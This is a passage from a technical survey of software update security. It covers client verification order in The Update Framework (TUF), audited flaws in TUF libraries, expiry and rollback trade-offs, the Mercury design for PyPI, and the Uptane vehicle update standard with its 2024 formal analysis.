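The order of the checks also matters. The client can safely check a file's hash before its signatures because the hash comes from metadata it has already verified, and a mismatch lets it reject a bad file quickly. But the client has to read the version number from the file itself. Until 2020, the specification told clients to check the version numbers of snapshot and targets files before their signatures. *Checking version after verifying signatures* (erickt, 2020) pointed out that this exposed clients to bugs in the code that reads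 the file, and the maintainers changed the order.

A further problem is that a signature covers a standardised form of the metadata, not its exact bytes. In Morphir's format, standardising also converts text to a single Unicode spelling. The letter "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by an accent, and the same signature is valid for both. Someone with the online snapshot and timestamp keys, but not the offline targets key, could therefore change the spelling in a targets file and sign new snapshot and timestamp files to match. Morphir requires clients to reject text that is not already in the standard spelling, but its own Rust client does not do so yet.

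### After a failed cycle

When a check fails, the client generally discards the new file, ends the cycle and reports the error. TUF leaves the response to the updater. Morphir's client, for example, records a security event and may then try another mirror, whose files must pass the same checks. Installed software keeps running even if the repository's metadata has expired.

The specification requires that a failure not prevent later updates. Suppose the connection drops after the client has saved timestamp 58 but before it receives snapshot 42. The disk then holds timestamp 58, snapshot 41 and targets 12. This mixture is harmless because the client uses the old files only to set minimum versions, and it installs nothing until it has verified a complete chain.

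However, step 5.4.3.1 requires the client to end the cycle without an error if the new timestamp file has the same version number as the stored one, because nothing should have changed. On its next attempt, the interrupted client would receive timestamp 58 again and stop without requesting snapshot 42. It would have to wait for timestamp 59.

The same rule can hide a freeze attack. If an attacker keeps replaying timestamp 57 to a client that already has it, every update cycle ends before the expiry check in step 5.4.4. A client that followed the text literally would detect nothing wrong until its root file expired. Implementers can solve both problems by having the client continue with the stored timestamp file when the versions are equal and recheck its expiry date. The interrupted client then requests snapshot 42, and the frozen client reports that its timestamp has expired.

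### Flaws in real clients

In August 2022, four consultants from the German security company X41 D-Sec spent 18 person-days auditing python-tuf 2.0.0 and the specification. In *Source Code Audit on The Update Framework*, Sesterhenn, Gommans and colleagues (2022) rated the project's security as highly mature. They found one medium-severity and three low-severity vulnerabilities, and made eight further notes. None of these vulnerabilities let an attacker without keys get a false update past the client.

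The medium-severity flaw was in sample code for setting up a repository. The code did not restrict access to the private key files, so on most Linux systems any user of the machine could read the keys and sign false updates. The auditors recommended creating empty files with restricted permissions before generating the keys.

Two of the low-severity flaws affected a script that python-tuf's developers used to check their own releases. The script compared files by type, size and modification time, so it could miss changes to their contents, and the auditors recommended comparing the full contents. The script also built its reference copy from the code on GitHub without verifying that code, so it would have missed an intruder's changes there. The auditors advised the developers to sign their code changes or stop signing the releases, because the release signatures gave a false sense of security.

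The third low-severity flaw affected clients. Python-tuf stores metadata in JSON and must parse a file before it can verify the signatures inside. Python's parser took 3.6 seconds to read a number 1 MiB long and 57.9 seconds to read one of 4 MiB. At python-tuf's limit of 5 million bytes, the delay was about two minutes. An attacker without keys could put such a number in an unsigned part of the file, where it would cause no error, and the delay might make users give up on the update. The auditors recommended a fix in Python itself. Checking hashes before parsing protects snapshot and targets files from this attack, provided the metadata lists their hashes, but the client has no hash for a new root or timestamp file.

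An earlier version of the TUF specification required clients to discard a new root file with the same version number as the old one and proceed, but did not specify at which step. Continuing at the wrong step could skip the root's expiry check or let an attacker without keys trap the client in an endless loop. Python-tuf continued at the correct step. The specification now requires the client to end the update cycle if the new version number is not exactly one higher than the old one.

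An earlier flaw in python-tuf was more serious. According to GitHub's *GHSA-f8mr-jv2c-v8mg*, the client could later trust a root file that had failed verification. An attacker who controlled the connection could use this to take over the chain of trust for future updates. While investigating, the developers found that python-tuf also never checked a new root file against the new file's own keys and threshold.

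Go-tuf, a Go implementation of TUF, had a flaw that allowed rollback attacks. According to AVID, a vulnerability database, the client compared new version numbers with zero instead of the versions it had stored, so every number passed the check. In the worked example, this client would have accepted both timestamp 55 and the attacker's snapshot listing targets 11.

Tough, a TUF library from Amazon Web Services, did not check that each new root file had the next version number. According to GitHub's *tough root metadata version is not checked for sequential versioning* (2025), the flaw affected all versions before 0.20.0. Miggo's *CVE-2025-2885* describes how someone who controlled the repository's storage could replace a root file with an older one that still had enough valid signatures. In the worked example, the client asks for root 5 and receives root 3. If the root keys have not changed,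 the signatures are valid, and the client goes back to trusting any other keys that the publisher revoked in root 4.

Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-23992* (2026) describes a go-tuf flaw, disclosed in January 2026, that let the client accept a signature threshold of 0, which a file with no signatures satisfies. An attacker could exploit this only if the repository's owners had made a mistake or someone had compromised the repository. Go Vulnerability Database's *GO-2026-4349* (2026) locates the fault in the handling of delegations. The X41 auditors had tried invalid thresholds on python-tuf in 2022 and reported no such flaw. Cappos and Pühringer cited the go-tuf advisory when they changed the specification to require every threshold to be at least 1.

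Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Go implementation of The Update Framework (TUF)* (2026) describes another go-tuf flaw from the same month. A malformed server response could trigger an internal error and stop the client from working, but the flaw did not let the attacker install anything.

Tough also had the counting bug described above. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-6966*, an attacker could duplicate a valid signature to reach a delegated role's threshold, and the client would accept forged metadata. An attacker with one of a developer team's keys could therefore sign metadata on behalf of the whole team.

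| Library | Check that was missing or faulty | Fixed in | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| python-tuf | New root checked against its own keys (5.3.4) | 0.14.0 | GitHub |
| go-tuf | Comparison with stored versions (5.4.3.1 and 5.5.5) | 0.3.0 | AVID |
| tough | Root version exactly one higher (5.3.5) | 0.20.0 | GitHub |
| go-tuf | Threshold of at least 1 | 2.3.1 | Ubuntu |
| tough | Each key counted once, for delegated roles | 0.22.0 | OSV |

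Reviewers should look for go-tuf 2.4.1 or later. In *Accepted golang-github-theupdateframework-go-tuf 2.4.1+0.7.0-1 (source) into unstable*, the Debian developer Josefsson (2026) lists fixes in that release for both January flaws and a third, CVE-2026-24686.

A client with any of the flaws in the table still installs genuine updates, so its developers may not notice the missing check in ordinary use. They need tests that give the client bad metadata, such as an old timestamp, a duplicated signature, or a root file with the wrong version number. Morphir publishes test files for this purpose, including expired and altered metadata.

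A client can follow every step and still accept files meant for another repository. In an audit of go-tuf, X41 D-Sec (2023) found that an attacker could take files from one repository and offer them as updates in another if both used the same signing keys. The files are genuine, but installing the wrong software could break the machine or, in some circumstances, let an attacker in. Publishers can prevent this by using separate keys for each repository. The auditors also suggested adding a random value to each project's root metadata, so that one project's root file would not be valid for another.

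## Choosing expiry times and stopping rollback in large repositories

A client cannot tell a replayed metadata file from a current one until the file expires, so the expiry date determines how long an attacker can hide an update.

### How long a freeze can last

Suppose a publisher makes each timestamp file valid for 1 day, each snapshot file for 7 days, each targets file for 90 days and each root file for 365 days. On Tuesday it releases a security fix. An attacker who can replace any response wants to hide the fix from a client, which is called a freeze attack. According to Samuel and colleagues, the freeze can last only until the earliest expiry date among the files that the attacker cannot sign.

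- **No key stolen: up to 1 day.** The attacker replays the last timestamp file from before the fix, and the client rejects it once it expires.
- **Timestamp key stolen: up to 7 days.** The attacker signs a fresh timestamp file every day but always points it at the old snapshot file, which eventually expires.
- **Timestamp and snapshot keys stolen: up to 90 days.** The attacker also signs new snapshot files that list the old targets file, so the client notices nothing until the targets file expires.

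A thief who also had the targets keys could keep hiding updates for up to 365 days, but would have little reason to, since they could also install malware. A thief with the root keys would face no time limit.

A freeze lasts the full expiry period only if the publisher signed the old file just before the fix. If the snapshot role last signed on the Friday before the Tuesday release, its file expires three days after the release. These limits also depend on the client rechecking the expiry dates of its stored files, which the specification, read literally, does not always require.

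An attacker who controls a client's connection can also keep the client out of date indefinitely without causing an error. With no keys, they can keep it almost one day behind by passing on the previous day's genuine timestamp file each day. With the timestamp key, they can keep it almost a week behind.

### Choosing the times

Samuel and colleagues suggest matching each file's expiry time to how often the file changes. The timestamp file should expire quickly, but if mirrors copy the repository once a day, it has to last at least one to two days. The snapshot file should last not much longer than the usual gap between changes to the targets metadata, and the targets file about as long as the usual gap between releases. The root file can last for several years. A short expiry would force the root key holders to take their keys out of storage more often, and a client that had been off for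 a long time could not tell whether an expired root file was an attacker's replay.

The table compares the worked example with two real policies. Morphir publishes maximum lifetimes for its official repository. The figures for Thomson Reuters are the days left before expiry on 9 June 2026.

| Keys stolen | Worked example | Morphir | Thomson Reuters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 day | 1 day | 7 days |
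| Timestamp | 7 days | 7 days | 9 days |
| Timestamp and snapshot | 90 days | 30 days | 360 days |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | 365 days | 366 days | 360 days |

The third row matters most for a repository that keeps both the timestamp and snapshot keys online, as Thomson Reuters does. An intruder on the signing system may get both keys, in which case the 7-day snapshot expiry gives no protection. The limit then depends on when the targets file expires, and people usually sign that file by hand. A publisher can shorten the limit only by having them sign more often, even when nothing has changed. With a 3-of-5 threshold, a 90-day expiry requires about 12 signatures a year, and a 30-day expiry about 36.

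### The cost of a missed signing

When a file expires before the publisher replaces it, every client stops receiving updates, including security fixes. A client cannot distinguish the publisher's mistake from a freeze attack. A later section covers deployed repositories whose signatures have expired.

An expiry time has to cover the interval between signings plus the time needed to notice and repair a failure. If a server signs a 24-hour timestamp file every 6 hours, administrators have about 18 hours to fix a broken signing job before clients are affected. If it signs once every 24 hours, any delay halts all updates. Thomson Reuters signs a new timestamp file every day, and each file lasts seven days, which leaves six days for repairs. The longer expiry also lets an attacker with no keys hide an update for a week instead of a day. For the root and targets files, which a person must sign,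 signing opens 60 days before expiry.

### Clocks that an attacker can set

Expiry dates protect a client only if its clock is right. Many computers set their clocks from a time server, and if a client doesn't authenticate that server, an attacker who can replace the repository's responses can often replace the time as well. An attacker who saves the timestamp file of 1 March and keeps telling the client that it is 1 March can freeze its updates indefinitely, because the file never appears to expire. Samuel and colleagues warned about this in 2010, and TUF still has no complete answer. The Update Framework lists as an open question whether to offer a mode for users whose clocks are wrong.

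Setting a client's clock forward makes every file look expired, so the client refuses all updates and reports an error. An attacker could block updates more easily by cutting the connection. Neither attack affects the version checks, so a client that has seen version 57 of the timestamp file rejects version 55 whatever the date.

Some small devices have no clock that runs while they are off, and start each time from a fixed date such as 1 January 1970. To such a device, no metadata has expired. Its developers have several partial remedies:

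- The device can refuse any date earlier than the build date of its own software. This rules out files that had expired by then, but does not reveal a freeze that begins later.
- The device can remember the latest date it has seen and never go back. It should take that date only from signed files, because an attacker who could send it a false date in 2090 would block its updates until then. TUF's 2010 format included a signed creation time, which would serve this purpose. The current format has only an expiry date, although publishers may add fields.
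- The device can send a random number to a server, which signs the number together with its answer. A replayed answer contains the wrong number, so the device needs no clock to detect it. However, the server must sign every answer with an online key, and an ordinary mirror cannot do that.

Samuel and colleagues also recommend sending the timestamp file over an encrypted connection as an extra defence against freezes. Each connection begins with fresh random values, so an attacker on the network cannot replay an earlier one, but this gives no protection if the attacker controls the server. Devices can use the random-number method to ask a trusted server for the time, and Uptane, covered in the next section, provides this as one of its methods for vehicles.

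### Software the client has yet to install

Expiry limits how long an attacker can hide new releases. Version numbers stop an attacker from bringing back old releases, but only if the client has recorded the number. Many package managers recorded it only for projects the user had installed.

Suppose a user visits PyPI in January, when Django's metadata is at version 8, and installs only Bcrypt, a library for protecting passwords. In March an attacker breaks into PyPI, and the user decides to install Django. The attacker serves version 5 of Django's metadata, which has the developers' genuine signature. The client has no record of version 8, so it accepts version 5 and installs a release with known flaws.

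TUF's earlier design closed this gap, but it required the client to download the metadata of every project on the repository. The design's snapshot file listed a hash for each project's metadata. Comparing two hashes shows that a file has changed, but not which version is newer, so the client had to read the version numbers inside the metadata files.

Mercury, the system that Kuppusamy and colleagues presented at the USENIX Annual Technical Conference in 2017, puts the version numbers in the snapshot file. The repository signs this list with an online key whenever a project changes. TUF has since adopted the method, which is why the client in the previous section could compare snapshot 42 with snapshot 41. To install Django, a client does the following:

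1. It downloads the differences between its stored list and the current one.
2. It checks that no project's version number has fallen, then stores the new list.
3. It downloads only Django's metadata and checks that the version number signed by the developers equals the number in the list.

The list is useful even if an intruder controls the key that signs it. If the intruder lists Django at version 5, the second step fails because the stored list gives version 8. If the intruder lists version 9 but supplies the developers' version 5, the third step fails. The intruder can still supply an outdated version that is no older than the one in the stored list. If Django has reached version 12, the client will accept any version from 8 to 11.

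### What Mercury costs on PyPI

To measure the savings, the researchers used the same month of PyPI traffic as the Diplomat study. The log contained about 70 million requests from 1.2 million internet addresses, and they counted each address as one user. They generated a new set of metadata each time a project changed, 10,981 sets in all, and calculated how much of it each user would have had to download. They compared the results with the average package size of 660 KB.

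| System | New user | Returning after a month | After recovery from a break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project signatures only, with the gap | 0.1% | 0.003% | No recovery procedure |
| Mercury | 48% | 3.5% | 48% |
| Mercury with hashes | 360% | 24% | 361% |
| TUF with separate version files | 1,152% | 171% | 350% |
| Earlier TUF | 3,092% | 320% | 350% |

Percentages are relative to the average package size. For a returning user, Mercury's 3.5% was 23 KB a month, compared with 2.1 MB for the earlier TUF. The researchers devised the version with separate version files, which nobody had deployed, to see whether a form of TUF that used less bandwidth would be enough. Each developer would sign a small file containing only a version number. This still used too much bandwidth because a new client had to download nearly 60,000 signatures, which do not compress.

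The total depends heavily on new users, since automated build systems often start from an empty machine and download everything again. If every address in the log had belonged to a new user, these users would have downloaded 2.2 TB of packages, plus 0.4 TB of metadata with Mercury or 23.9 TB with the earlier TUF.

The row for Mercury with hashes shows how much the protection against stolen targets keys, discussed earlier, adds to downloads. On PyPI, the hashes would have increased a returning user's monthly download about sevenfold, to 156 KB. A repository with a few dozen projects can include them with almost no increase in download size.

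Mercury requires new users to download more data as the number of projects grows. The researchers estimated that this download would exceed the size of an average package once PyPI had about 256,000 projects, although scaling up their own figure of 319 KB proportionally gives about 123,000. One proposal, snapshot Merkle trees, would let a client download only the entry for the package it wants, with a short proof that the entry belongs to the signed snapshot. *Which of these should block releases?*, a list of planned changes to TUF, shows that the proposal still needs implementation and approval. A client that downloaded only one entry would no longer learn the version numbers of other projects, so someone else would have to check that those numbers never decreased.

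### The fast-forward attack and its recovery

Mercury trusts the repository for version numbers, which allows the fast-forward attack described earlier. While an intruder lists a higher version number than the one the developers signed, the third step fails and the client refuses to install the project. Kuppusamy and colleagues consider this much less serious than a rollback, since an intruder can block a package just as well by not serving it.

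But the damage outlasts the break-in, because clients keep the false version number and reject the genuine list as a rollback. The developers could skip to a version above the false number, unless the intruder used the highest number the format allows.

To recover, administrators restore the repository's metadata and packages from an offline backup made before the break-in. The root key holders then sign a new root file that replaces the timestamp and snapshot keys. Clients that receive it delete their stored timestamp and snapshot files (step 5.3.11) and accept the genuine list. On PyPI, this would have required each client to download 320 KB.

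In 2021, the maintainers of The Update Framework discussed a more selective rule, under which a client would discard its snapshot file only if the new keys no longer verified it. One maintainer pointed out that if the stored timestamp file listed snapshot version 1,000,000,000 and the new one listed version 1, the client would report a rollback and stop before it reached the snapshot file. The maintainer preferred a simpler principle, that a client should never compare new metadata with files that the current keys do not verify. The published rule avoids the problem by having the client delete both the timestamp and snapshot files when either key changes. Administrators should still replace both keys after a break-in, because the intruder may have copied both.

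Deleting the files also leaves the client unprotected against rollback until it has stored a new list. Harriman (2024), in *5.6.7 role not in snapshot*, described the procedure as a way for a repository to perform a sanctioned rollback on itself. A repository can remove a project from its list only during this procedure, because clients otherwise treat a missing entry as an attack. Docker and Flynn therefore kept deleted projects in their snapshot files.

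A faulty client can suffer similar damage without such a break-in. According to OSV's *GHSA-76g3-38jv-wxh4* (2025), the TUF client tough stored a timestamp file even when it had failed the rollback check. The advisory rates the flaw as medium severity. Clients must discard a rejected file before it can affect later comparisons.

### First-time clients

A client that has never contacted a repository has no stored list, so an attacker who controls the repository can give it an old version of any project, provided the developers' metadata for that version has not expired. If developers' files last 90 days, the attacker can go back at most 90 days. The attacker cannot replace the software with malware if the developers sign with offline keys, but an old release with a known vulnerability may serve the same purpose.

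Kuppusamy and colleagues recommend shipping the latest root and snapshot files with the package manager. A new client then starts with a list of versions and is exposed only to rollbacks among versions released after that list. If the package manager is a year old, most of the software on the repository could still be open to rollback. Build systems that start from an empty machine have the same problem on every run, unless their operators keep the metadata between runs or update the copy in the machine's image.

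For more protection, administrators could sign a copy of the snapshot file with offline keys every month. A new client would check that this copy was less than a month old, then reject any online snapshot with a lower version number. An intruder with the online keys could then roll back only versions from the past month. Docker and Flynn chose not to use this feature because managing another set of offline keys was too much work. Also, if an administrator forgot to sign one month, users would wrongly conclude that an attack was under way.

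## Updating the many computers of a vehicle with Uptane

A TUF client verifies updates for one machine, but a car contains dozens of small computers called electronic control units (ECUs), which run parts such as the engine, brakes, airbags and door locks. *Uptane* (2016), by Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues, adapted TUF so that carmakers could update these computers remotely. The design has since become the Uptane Standard, which specifies what the carmaker's servers and the ECUs must do.

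### What vehicles add

A vehicle's electronic control units (ECUs) differ widely in power. Some can store and check all of TUF's metadata, while others can reasonably check only a single signature. They communicate over internal networks called buses. A CAN bus carries up to 1 megabit per second, but a cheaper LIN bus, which might link the windows and door locks, carries at most 20 kilobits per second. A 1-megabyte image (the complete software for one ECU) would occupy a LIN bus for almost seven minutes. Few ECUs have their own internet connection. Uptane calls the ECU that downloads and distributes updates the Primary, and the ECUs it serves Secondaries.

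The carmaker also has to choose software for each vehicle. Two cars of the same model may contain different ECUs, and one owner may have paid for features that the other has not. Suppliers maintain the software for the ECUs they make, and the carmaker may not have the source code. The carmaker has to find images that work together in each car and be able to withdraw a faulty one at short notice.

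An update can also make a car unsafe without containing any malware. An attacker who blocks part of an update leaves some ECUs on old versions that may not work with the new versions on others. A mixed-bundles attack, which sends different genuine sets of images to different ECUs, can have the same effect. If an ECU has room for only one image, an attacker can send it meaningless data that overwrites its working software. None of these attacks requires a stolen key, because an attacker who controls one device on a bus can send messages that appear to come from any other.

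### Two repositories instead of one

To choose software for each vehicle, a server has to sign a different list for every car that asks. If a million cars each ask once a day, the server must sign about 12 lists a second, which is possible only with an online key. Anyone who broke into that server could then sign malware for the whole fleet. With offline keys, people would in practice sign one list for all cars every few weeks, and the carmaker couldn't adapt the list to each vehicle or withdraw a faulty image the same day.

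Uptane avoids this choice by using two repositories, each with TUF's four roles (root, targets, snapshot and timestamp):

- The *Image repository* holds all approved images and the metadata that lists them. People sign its targets metadata with offline keys, and its targets role can delegate to suppliers. Uptane's deployment guide suggests that it might change every two weeks or every month.
- The *Director repository* tells each vehicle what to install. An automated process consults a database of vehicles and their ECUs, then uses online keys to sign a list for one car that assigns images to ECUs by serial number. The Director cannot delegate, and its root keys should stay offline.

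An ECU that checks both repositories accepts an image only if the Image repository lists it and the Director has assigned it to that ECU. The Director can therefore quickly choose images for each individual car, but only from those that holders of offline keys have approved.

Kuppusamy and colleagues first considered adding a director role to a single TUF repository. This stopped someone who had only the director's keys from installing malware on an ECU that checked all the metadata. But an attacker with no keys could still disable a car by tampering with its internal network traffic. The researchers added four defences, which the current Standard has partly relaxed.

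| Weakness | Defence in the 2016 design | Version 2.1.0 of the Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Bad data overwrites an ECU's only image | Storage for a second image, or for the changes | Recommends a backup of the working image |
| ECUs receive different sets of images | The Primary broadcasts the same metadata to all of them at once | The Primary must supply the metadata, by any method |
| Some ECUs miss an update | Each ECU signs a report of what it has installed | Requires the reports |
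| ECUs lack a reliable clock | A time server signs the time together with a random number from the ECU | Requires a secure source of time, of any kind |

Uptane (2022) removed its own time server from version 2.0.0 so that carmakers could choose another reliable time source. The deployment guide recommends authenticated network time and advises against GPS, because attackers often fake the civilian signal.

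### A brake update from the supplier to the car

The Standard's example of an ordinary update is a new image for an electronic brake control module. Suppose the module in one car runs version 7, and its supplier, Acme, has finished version 8.

Acme writes targets metadata for `acme-brakes-8.img`, listing the image's length and hashes, a release counter of 8, and the identifiers of the hardware that can run it. Acme signs the metadata with offline keys, which the carmaker has already confirmed by telephone or certified mail and to which it has delegated every name beginning with `acme-`. The carmaker can also sign for a supplier that prefers not to. The carmaker then adds Acme's files to the Image repository, where the snapshot and timestamp roles sign new metadata. It also records in the Director's database that brake version 8 works only with version 5 or later of the stability-control software.

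The car then reports what it has installed. Each ECU signs a version report that contains its serial number, the name and hashes of its current image, any attack it has detected and the latest time it has received. The report also includes a number that changes every cycle, so the Director can detect replayed reports. The Primary collects the reports into a *vehicle version manifest*, signs it and sends it to the Director.

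The Director looks up the car in its database and checks the signatures, the list of ECUs and the changing numbers. It finds brake version 7 and stability-control version 4, so the car needs two new images. It signs targets metadata that assigns `acme-brakes-8.img` to this brake module's serial number and the other image to the stability-control ECU, then signs matching snapshot and timestamp metadata. An attacker gains nothing by sending this list to another car, because the serial numbers would not match. A list with no updates contains no serial numbers, so the Standard requires it to include the vehicle's identifier instead.

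The Primary must perform what the Standard calls *full verification*, checking the Director's instructions against the Image repository. It gets the current time and verifies the Director's root, timestamp, snapshot and targets files much as a TUF client would. It also rejects the Director's list if it contains delegations, names an ECU twice or names an ECU that is not in the car. If the list contains anything new, the Primary verifies the same four files from the Image repository and follows the delegation to Acme's metadata.

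The Primary then compares the two entries for `acme-brakes-8.img`. The names, lengths and hashes must agree. The hardware identifiers and release counters must also agree if the carmaker requires it. If the entries use a release counter, it must not be lower than the previous one. After these checks, the Primary downloads the image, checks its hashes and passes the metadata and image to the brake module.

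The brake module checks the files again, because an attacker may have tampered with them inside the car or taken over the Primary. It should repeat the full verification if it can. If it lacks the resources, the Standard allows *partial verification*, in which the module gets the time and checks only the Director's targets file. It verifies the file's signature, version number and expiry date, and confirms that the file contains no delegations and lists no ECU twice. It doesn't have to read any metadata from the Image repository.

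In either case, the ECU then checks that the image is for its type of hardware, that the release counter has not decreased, and that the length and hashes match. It installs the image when conditions are safe, for example when the car is parked, and sends a new version report. An ECU that can perform neither type of verification must not receive updates over the air. Uptane leaves most of the installation procedure to the carmaker. A later section covers UniSUF, a vehicle framework that handles installation.

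### What an attacker gains from each theft

The Standard assumes that attackers can intercept and change traffic outside and inside the vehicle. It also assumes they can take over the Director or the Image repository but not both, and the Primary or a Secondary but not both in the same car. The table also covers combinations beyond those limits and shows the worst result for a Secondary when the attacker can change traffic inside the car.

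| Attacker also has | Full-verification ECU | Partial-verification ECU |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Delayed or mismatched updates | Delayed or mismatched updates |
| Director's online keys | Any combination of approved images | Any software |
| Image repository's keys | Blocked updates | Blocked updates |
| Director's online keys, one supplier's keys, and the Image repository's snapshot and timestamp keys | Any software on that supplier's ECUs | Any software |
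| The Primary | Delayed or mismatched updates | Delayed or mismatched updates |
| The Primary and the Director's online keys | Any combination of approved images | Any software |

**Director keys.** An intruder on the Director's server cannot install malware on a full-verification ECU, because the Image repository does not list it, but they can order a car to install approved images that do not work together. Release counters prevent them from replacing version 8 of the brake software with version 7, and hardware identifiers prevent them from assigning an image to the wrong type of ECU. The Standard recommends both fields but does not require either.

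The intruder can also keep signing lists that contain no updates. A full-verification ECU normally stops when it receives such a list, before it checks the Image repository, so it does not detect newer software. This can continue until the carmaker replaces the Director's keys, or until the old root file expires if the intruder also controls the car's connection and blocks the new root file.

A partial-verification ECU accepts anything signed with the Director's targets key, so an attacker who has that key and can send messages on the right bus can install any software on the ECU. An attacker without access to the inside of the car must still get past the Primary, which, if uncompromised, passes on only images that the Image repository has approved.

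A thief who has the Image repository's root keys can approve malware but cannot assign it to a car. The thief can stop updates by making the two repositories disagree, but so can anyone who controls the connection. This protection depends on how the carmaker fills the Director's database. If an automatic process copied every new entry from the Image repository, the Director would assign the malware to cars even if its own keys had not been stolen. TUF's automatic signing jobs have the same weakness.

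An attacker with the Director's keys, the supplier Acme's keys and the Image repository's snapshot and timestamp keys can install malware on every ECU whose software Acme signs. Other suppliers' ECUs remain protected if they perform full verification. If the attacker has the Image repository's top-level targets keys instead of Acme's, they can install malware on every ECU.

As on any TUF repository, the carmaker has to decide whether to keep the Image repository's snapshot and timestamp keys online. The deployment guide recommends online keys in most cases, although an attacker who breaks into the repository and has a supplier's key could then publish a malicious image immediately.

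An attacker who takes over the Primary but has no repository keys cannot install malware on either type of Secondary through Uptane, because even partial verification requires the Director's signature. They can withhold updates from the whole car and sign a false manifest, but they cannot forge the Secondaries' own reports, because each ECU has its own key. An attacker who also has the Director's keys can install anything on the car's partial-verification ECUs. The Standard does not cover the diagnostic interfaces that workshops use to reprogram ECUs, so a weak interface could give the attacker another way in.

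### Why partial verification makes keys hard to replace

A full-verification ECU learns about replacement keys from new root metadata, as any TUF client does. An ECU that uses the basic form of partial verification does not process root metadata, and checks signatures with a Director targets key that the carmaker installed when it built the car. The deployment guide says that the carmaker should update this ECU's root metadata by installing a new image that contains it. But the ECU uses the old key to check that image's signature, so a thief with the old key could install their own key first. Fedora's replacement of its signing key in 2008 had the same weakness.

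The Director's targets key is one of the easiest to steal because it is online. Requiring a threshold of signatures does not help an ECU that can check only one.

As a partial remedy, the Standard allows a partial-verification ECU to also check the Director's root metadata before the targets file, which gives it a secure way to accept a new targets key. If three root signatures are required, the ECU has to check three for each new root file, or up to six if the root keys have changed. Because root files change rarely, an ECU that is too slow for full verification may still manage this. Without this check, the safe way to change the targets key is to reprogram the ECU by hand in a workshop.

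Kuppusamy and colleagues recommended full verification for safety-critical ECUs and partial verification for the rest. The Standard recommends full verification for every Secondary that can perform it, but allows partial verification even for a brake controller. Anyone reviewing a vehicle's design should therefore ask which method each ECU uses and whether the ECUs that use partial verification check the Director's root file.

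### The formal analysis of 2024

*A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework* (Lorch, Larraz and colleagues, 2024) formally analyses version 2.1 of Uptane, using a mathematical model to search the system's possible behaviours for any that violate a stated rule. The model covers a car with one Primary and two Secondaries, leaves out delegations, and concentrates on Secondaries that perform the minimum partial verification.

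The researchers first used Tamarin, a tool for analyzing cryptographic protocols, to determine whether an attacker on each connection could forge new messages, replay old ones, or do neither. They then added an attacker with exactly those powers to a second model and ran it in Kind 2, a model checker that can handle version numbers and clocks. For each rule, Kind 2 tries either to prove that it always holds or to find a sequence of events that breaks it. Using Tamarin first spared the researchers from checking by hand whether each attack was cryptographically possible.

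They tested eight rules:

- ECUs accept only the latest targets metadata.
- The Director accepts only the latest manifest.
- Image versions never decrease.
- ECUs never accept software written by an attacker.
- The Director never accepts reports written by an attacker.
- ECUs never accept a list of incompatible images.
- The images installed in the car are always compatible with one another.
- ECUs never accept an image meant for different hardware.

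The researchers tested each rule against nine situations, for a total of 72 combinations. The situations ranged from no attacker to an attacker with every repository key, and included a stolen Primary key and a compromised supplier. Testing with and without each of four optional protections, such as release counters, would have raised the total to 1,152. The researchers instead used Kind 2 to find the smallest set of protections that had to be missing for an attack to work, rather than running each case separately.

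Full verification involves so many steps that the model checker often ran out of time at first. The researchers therefore merged the nine steps of the Primary's verification cycle into one, and proved that, for their model and rules, this neither hid real attacks nor produced false ones. The analysis then reached an answer in 69 of the 72 combinations. On a computer with 16 GB of memory, a proof took just under eight minutes on average. Lorch and colleagues report that an earlier analysis by Ioana Boureanu, who used Tamarin alone, needed servers with 400 GB of memory, and that some of its proofs took more than 20 hours or never finished.

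In the paper's model, an attacker who controlled all traffic inside and outside the car but had no keys could not install malware, even on a partial-verification ECU. This proof supports Uptane's central claim, but it does not apply to any product. The paper's text counts 14 proofs in total, while its results table shows 25.

Lorch and colleagues report six new vulnerabilities and five that were already known. In their table of attacks, three of the six are new attacks, and the other three are known attacks that require fewer keys or less access than earlier researchers had assumed.

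In a manifest replay attack, an attacker intercepts a car's manifest before it reaches the Director and delivers it later. The Director has never seen the numbers that change from one manifest to the next, so it accepts the manifest and chooses updates for software the car may no longer have. In a variant, an attacker inside the car's network holds back one ECU's report, and the Primary later includes it in a genuine manifest.

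One rollback attack requires no keys, but it works only if the carmaker omits two recommended protections: increasing metadata version numbers with every change and giving images release counters. The attacker blocks the messages that give the ECU the time, then replays an older list with the same version number, and the ECU accepts the older image.

An attacker without keys can freeze updates by again blocking the time messages and replaying the same list. If the ECU keeps using the last time it received, the list never expires. The Standard allows an ECU to use the most recent securely attested time but does not limit how old that time may be. The deployment guide gives conflicting instructions. It tells the Primary to continue if it cannot verify a time message, but also says that an ECU should end the update and report the error.

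Lorch and colleagues used their model to confirm that an attacker with the Director's keys and access to the car's internal network can install malware on partial-verification ECUs or roll back their software. They compared this with earlier work, which had assumed the attacker also needed the Image repository's targets keys. The deployment guide contains the same warning about partial verification, so carmakers that follow it should already know of the danger.

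Mixed bundles were a known attack. In the model, an attacker on the internal network could cause one without any keys. The 2016 design used broadcasts to prevent this, but the Standard does not require them.

According to Lorch and colleagues, the standards body accepted the findings and began working with them on changes. They write that version 2.1 addresses both manifest attacks. Under that version, the Director should check the time in each ECU's report, which can reveal an old report. There was an open GitHub issue for the freeze attack.

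The analysis could not show how real products behave, because the researchers knew of no complete, freely available implementation to test. A carmaker may also interpret an ambiguous passage more or less safely than they did. However, the conflicting instructions about time are in the published documents and can be fixed there.

### Earlier models and security tests

Two other groups used model-based testing on Uptane, deriving security tests from a description of how the system should behave or how someone might attack it. Kirk and colleagues (2021 and 2023) described Uptane in Communicating Sequential Processes, a mathematical notation for programs that exchange messages. Mahmood and colleagues (2020) used attack-defence trees, which break an attacker's goal into steps and match them with countermeasures.

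According to Lorch and colleagues, neither group's models revealed a new vulnerability. Both groups modeled only attacks that Uptane's designers had already listed, and neither considered an attacker inside the vehicle or the absence of optional protections. Kirk's group did not model more than one Secondary, and Mahmood's assumed that the attacker always had every repository key. Lorch and colleagues were presenting a competing method, but the gaps they describe matter because most of the new attacks in 2024 involved traffic inside the car, missing protections or attackers with few keys.

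### Versions, regulation and use

As of June 2026, the latest release on Uptane's list of official versions was 2.1.0. Uptane's *Changelog* (2023) dates it to 6 June 2023 and describes it as a minor release that mostly clarifies wording. The most significant addition was a reference to Scudo, an extension that protects software production. The Standard covers only delivery to the car, so malware that a supplier unknowingly signs passes all of Uptane's checks.

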